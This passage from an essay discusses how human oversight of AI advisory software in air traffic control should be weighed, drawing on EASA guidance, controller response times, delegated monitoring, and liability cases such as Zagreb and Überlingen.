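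EASA appears to recognise the problem. In its September paper, it says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk.

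By that test, a controller's approval should count for very little in a safety argument for tactical advice. In Westin's experiment, controllers took about five seconds to respond to an advisory, which is long enough to notice an obviously bad heading but not to check the wind data or the assumed climb rate. The software would have to be safe enough with only that much checking. A supervisor's approval of a new sector plan could reasonably count for more if the supervisor had spent half an hour testing it with separate traffic data.

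People can also oversee software by setting its limits beforehand and checking its results afterwards. A centre could restrict it to certain flights, and a grid company could cap the energy it may activate. According to mefby, EASA's June draft goes further for Level 3, proposing "remote oversight", where a person steps in after an alert, and "delegated oversight", where an independent system takes over the monitoring. Delegated oversight allows for the fact that a person can't always watch closely enough. But to avoid the failures of the Ohio alarms and the Swanwick backup, the monitoring system would need different software from the system it watches, and a monitor of its own.

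### Who is liable for bad advice

Courts have punished both controllers and their managers. After a mid-air collision near Zagreb in 1976 killed 176 people, a Yugoslav court sentenced one controller, who had been working in an understaffed centre, to seven years in prison. He served a little over two. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007 and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences. The trial could not decide the liability of the controller on duty, because a man who had lost his family in the collision murdered him in 2004.

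Neither case involved software that proposed an action, so neither shows how a court would treat a controller who followed bad advice from software. Liability also depends on the country and the kind of claim. In the United States, people harmed by a federal controller's negligence generally sue the government, not the controller. NERC penalizes companies, not the operators who work for them. A new EU product liability law treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software sold after 9 December 2026 can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The law doesn't protect controllers from criminal charges.

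IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, has a policy that controllers should not be liable when an automated system's proposed solution causes a loss of separation, or when they use inaccurate data that they could not check. It also wants controllers' legal responsibilities defined before they work with such systems. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that most aviation professionals in an EASA survey called for strong regulation of AI, and some feared that it would erode human skills.

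The second part of IFATCA's policy is easy to defend. If the software wrongly assumes that a heavy aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet a minute and the screen doesn't show that assumption, the controller cannot find the error in time. The first part is too broad if it covers a controller who accepts a turn straight towards an aircraft in plain view.

There is also a case for leaving responsibility with the controller. A person who answers for the result has a strong argument for refusing the software's advice, and for demanding the time and information needed to judge it. If liability moved entirely to the software's maker, managers might treat refusal as interference with a system that someone else had guaranteed. Controllers could then lose their authority over the traffic.

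But responsibility protects the right to refuse only if refusing has no hidden cost. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 proposals, the controller working without explanations refused 7 faulty ones and 198 good ones, so only

7 / (7 + 198) ≈ 3.4%

of the refusals stopped an error. A manager looking at those figures might tell the controller to trust the software more. A controller under that kind of pressure would still be responsible for bad advice but would find it harder to say no.

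Under a fairer rule, courts would judge a person by what they could have noticed in the time available. Controllers would be responsible for ignoring a visible conflict or switching off a warning. The control centre would be responsible for giving them too many aircraft or too little practice, and the software's maker for hidden errors in the advice. To apply this rule, courts would need a record of what the screen showed, when the advice appeared and how long the controller had to respond. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA already asks developers to record data for accident investigations. Controllers could use those records to defend themselves, though the records could also expose their mistakes.
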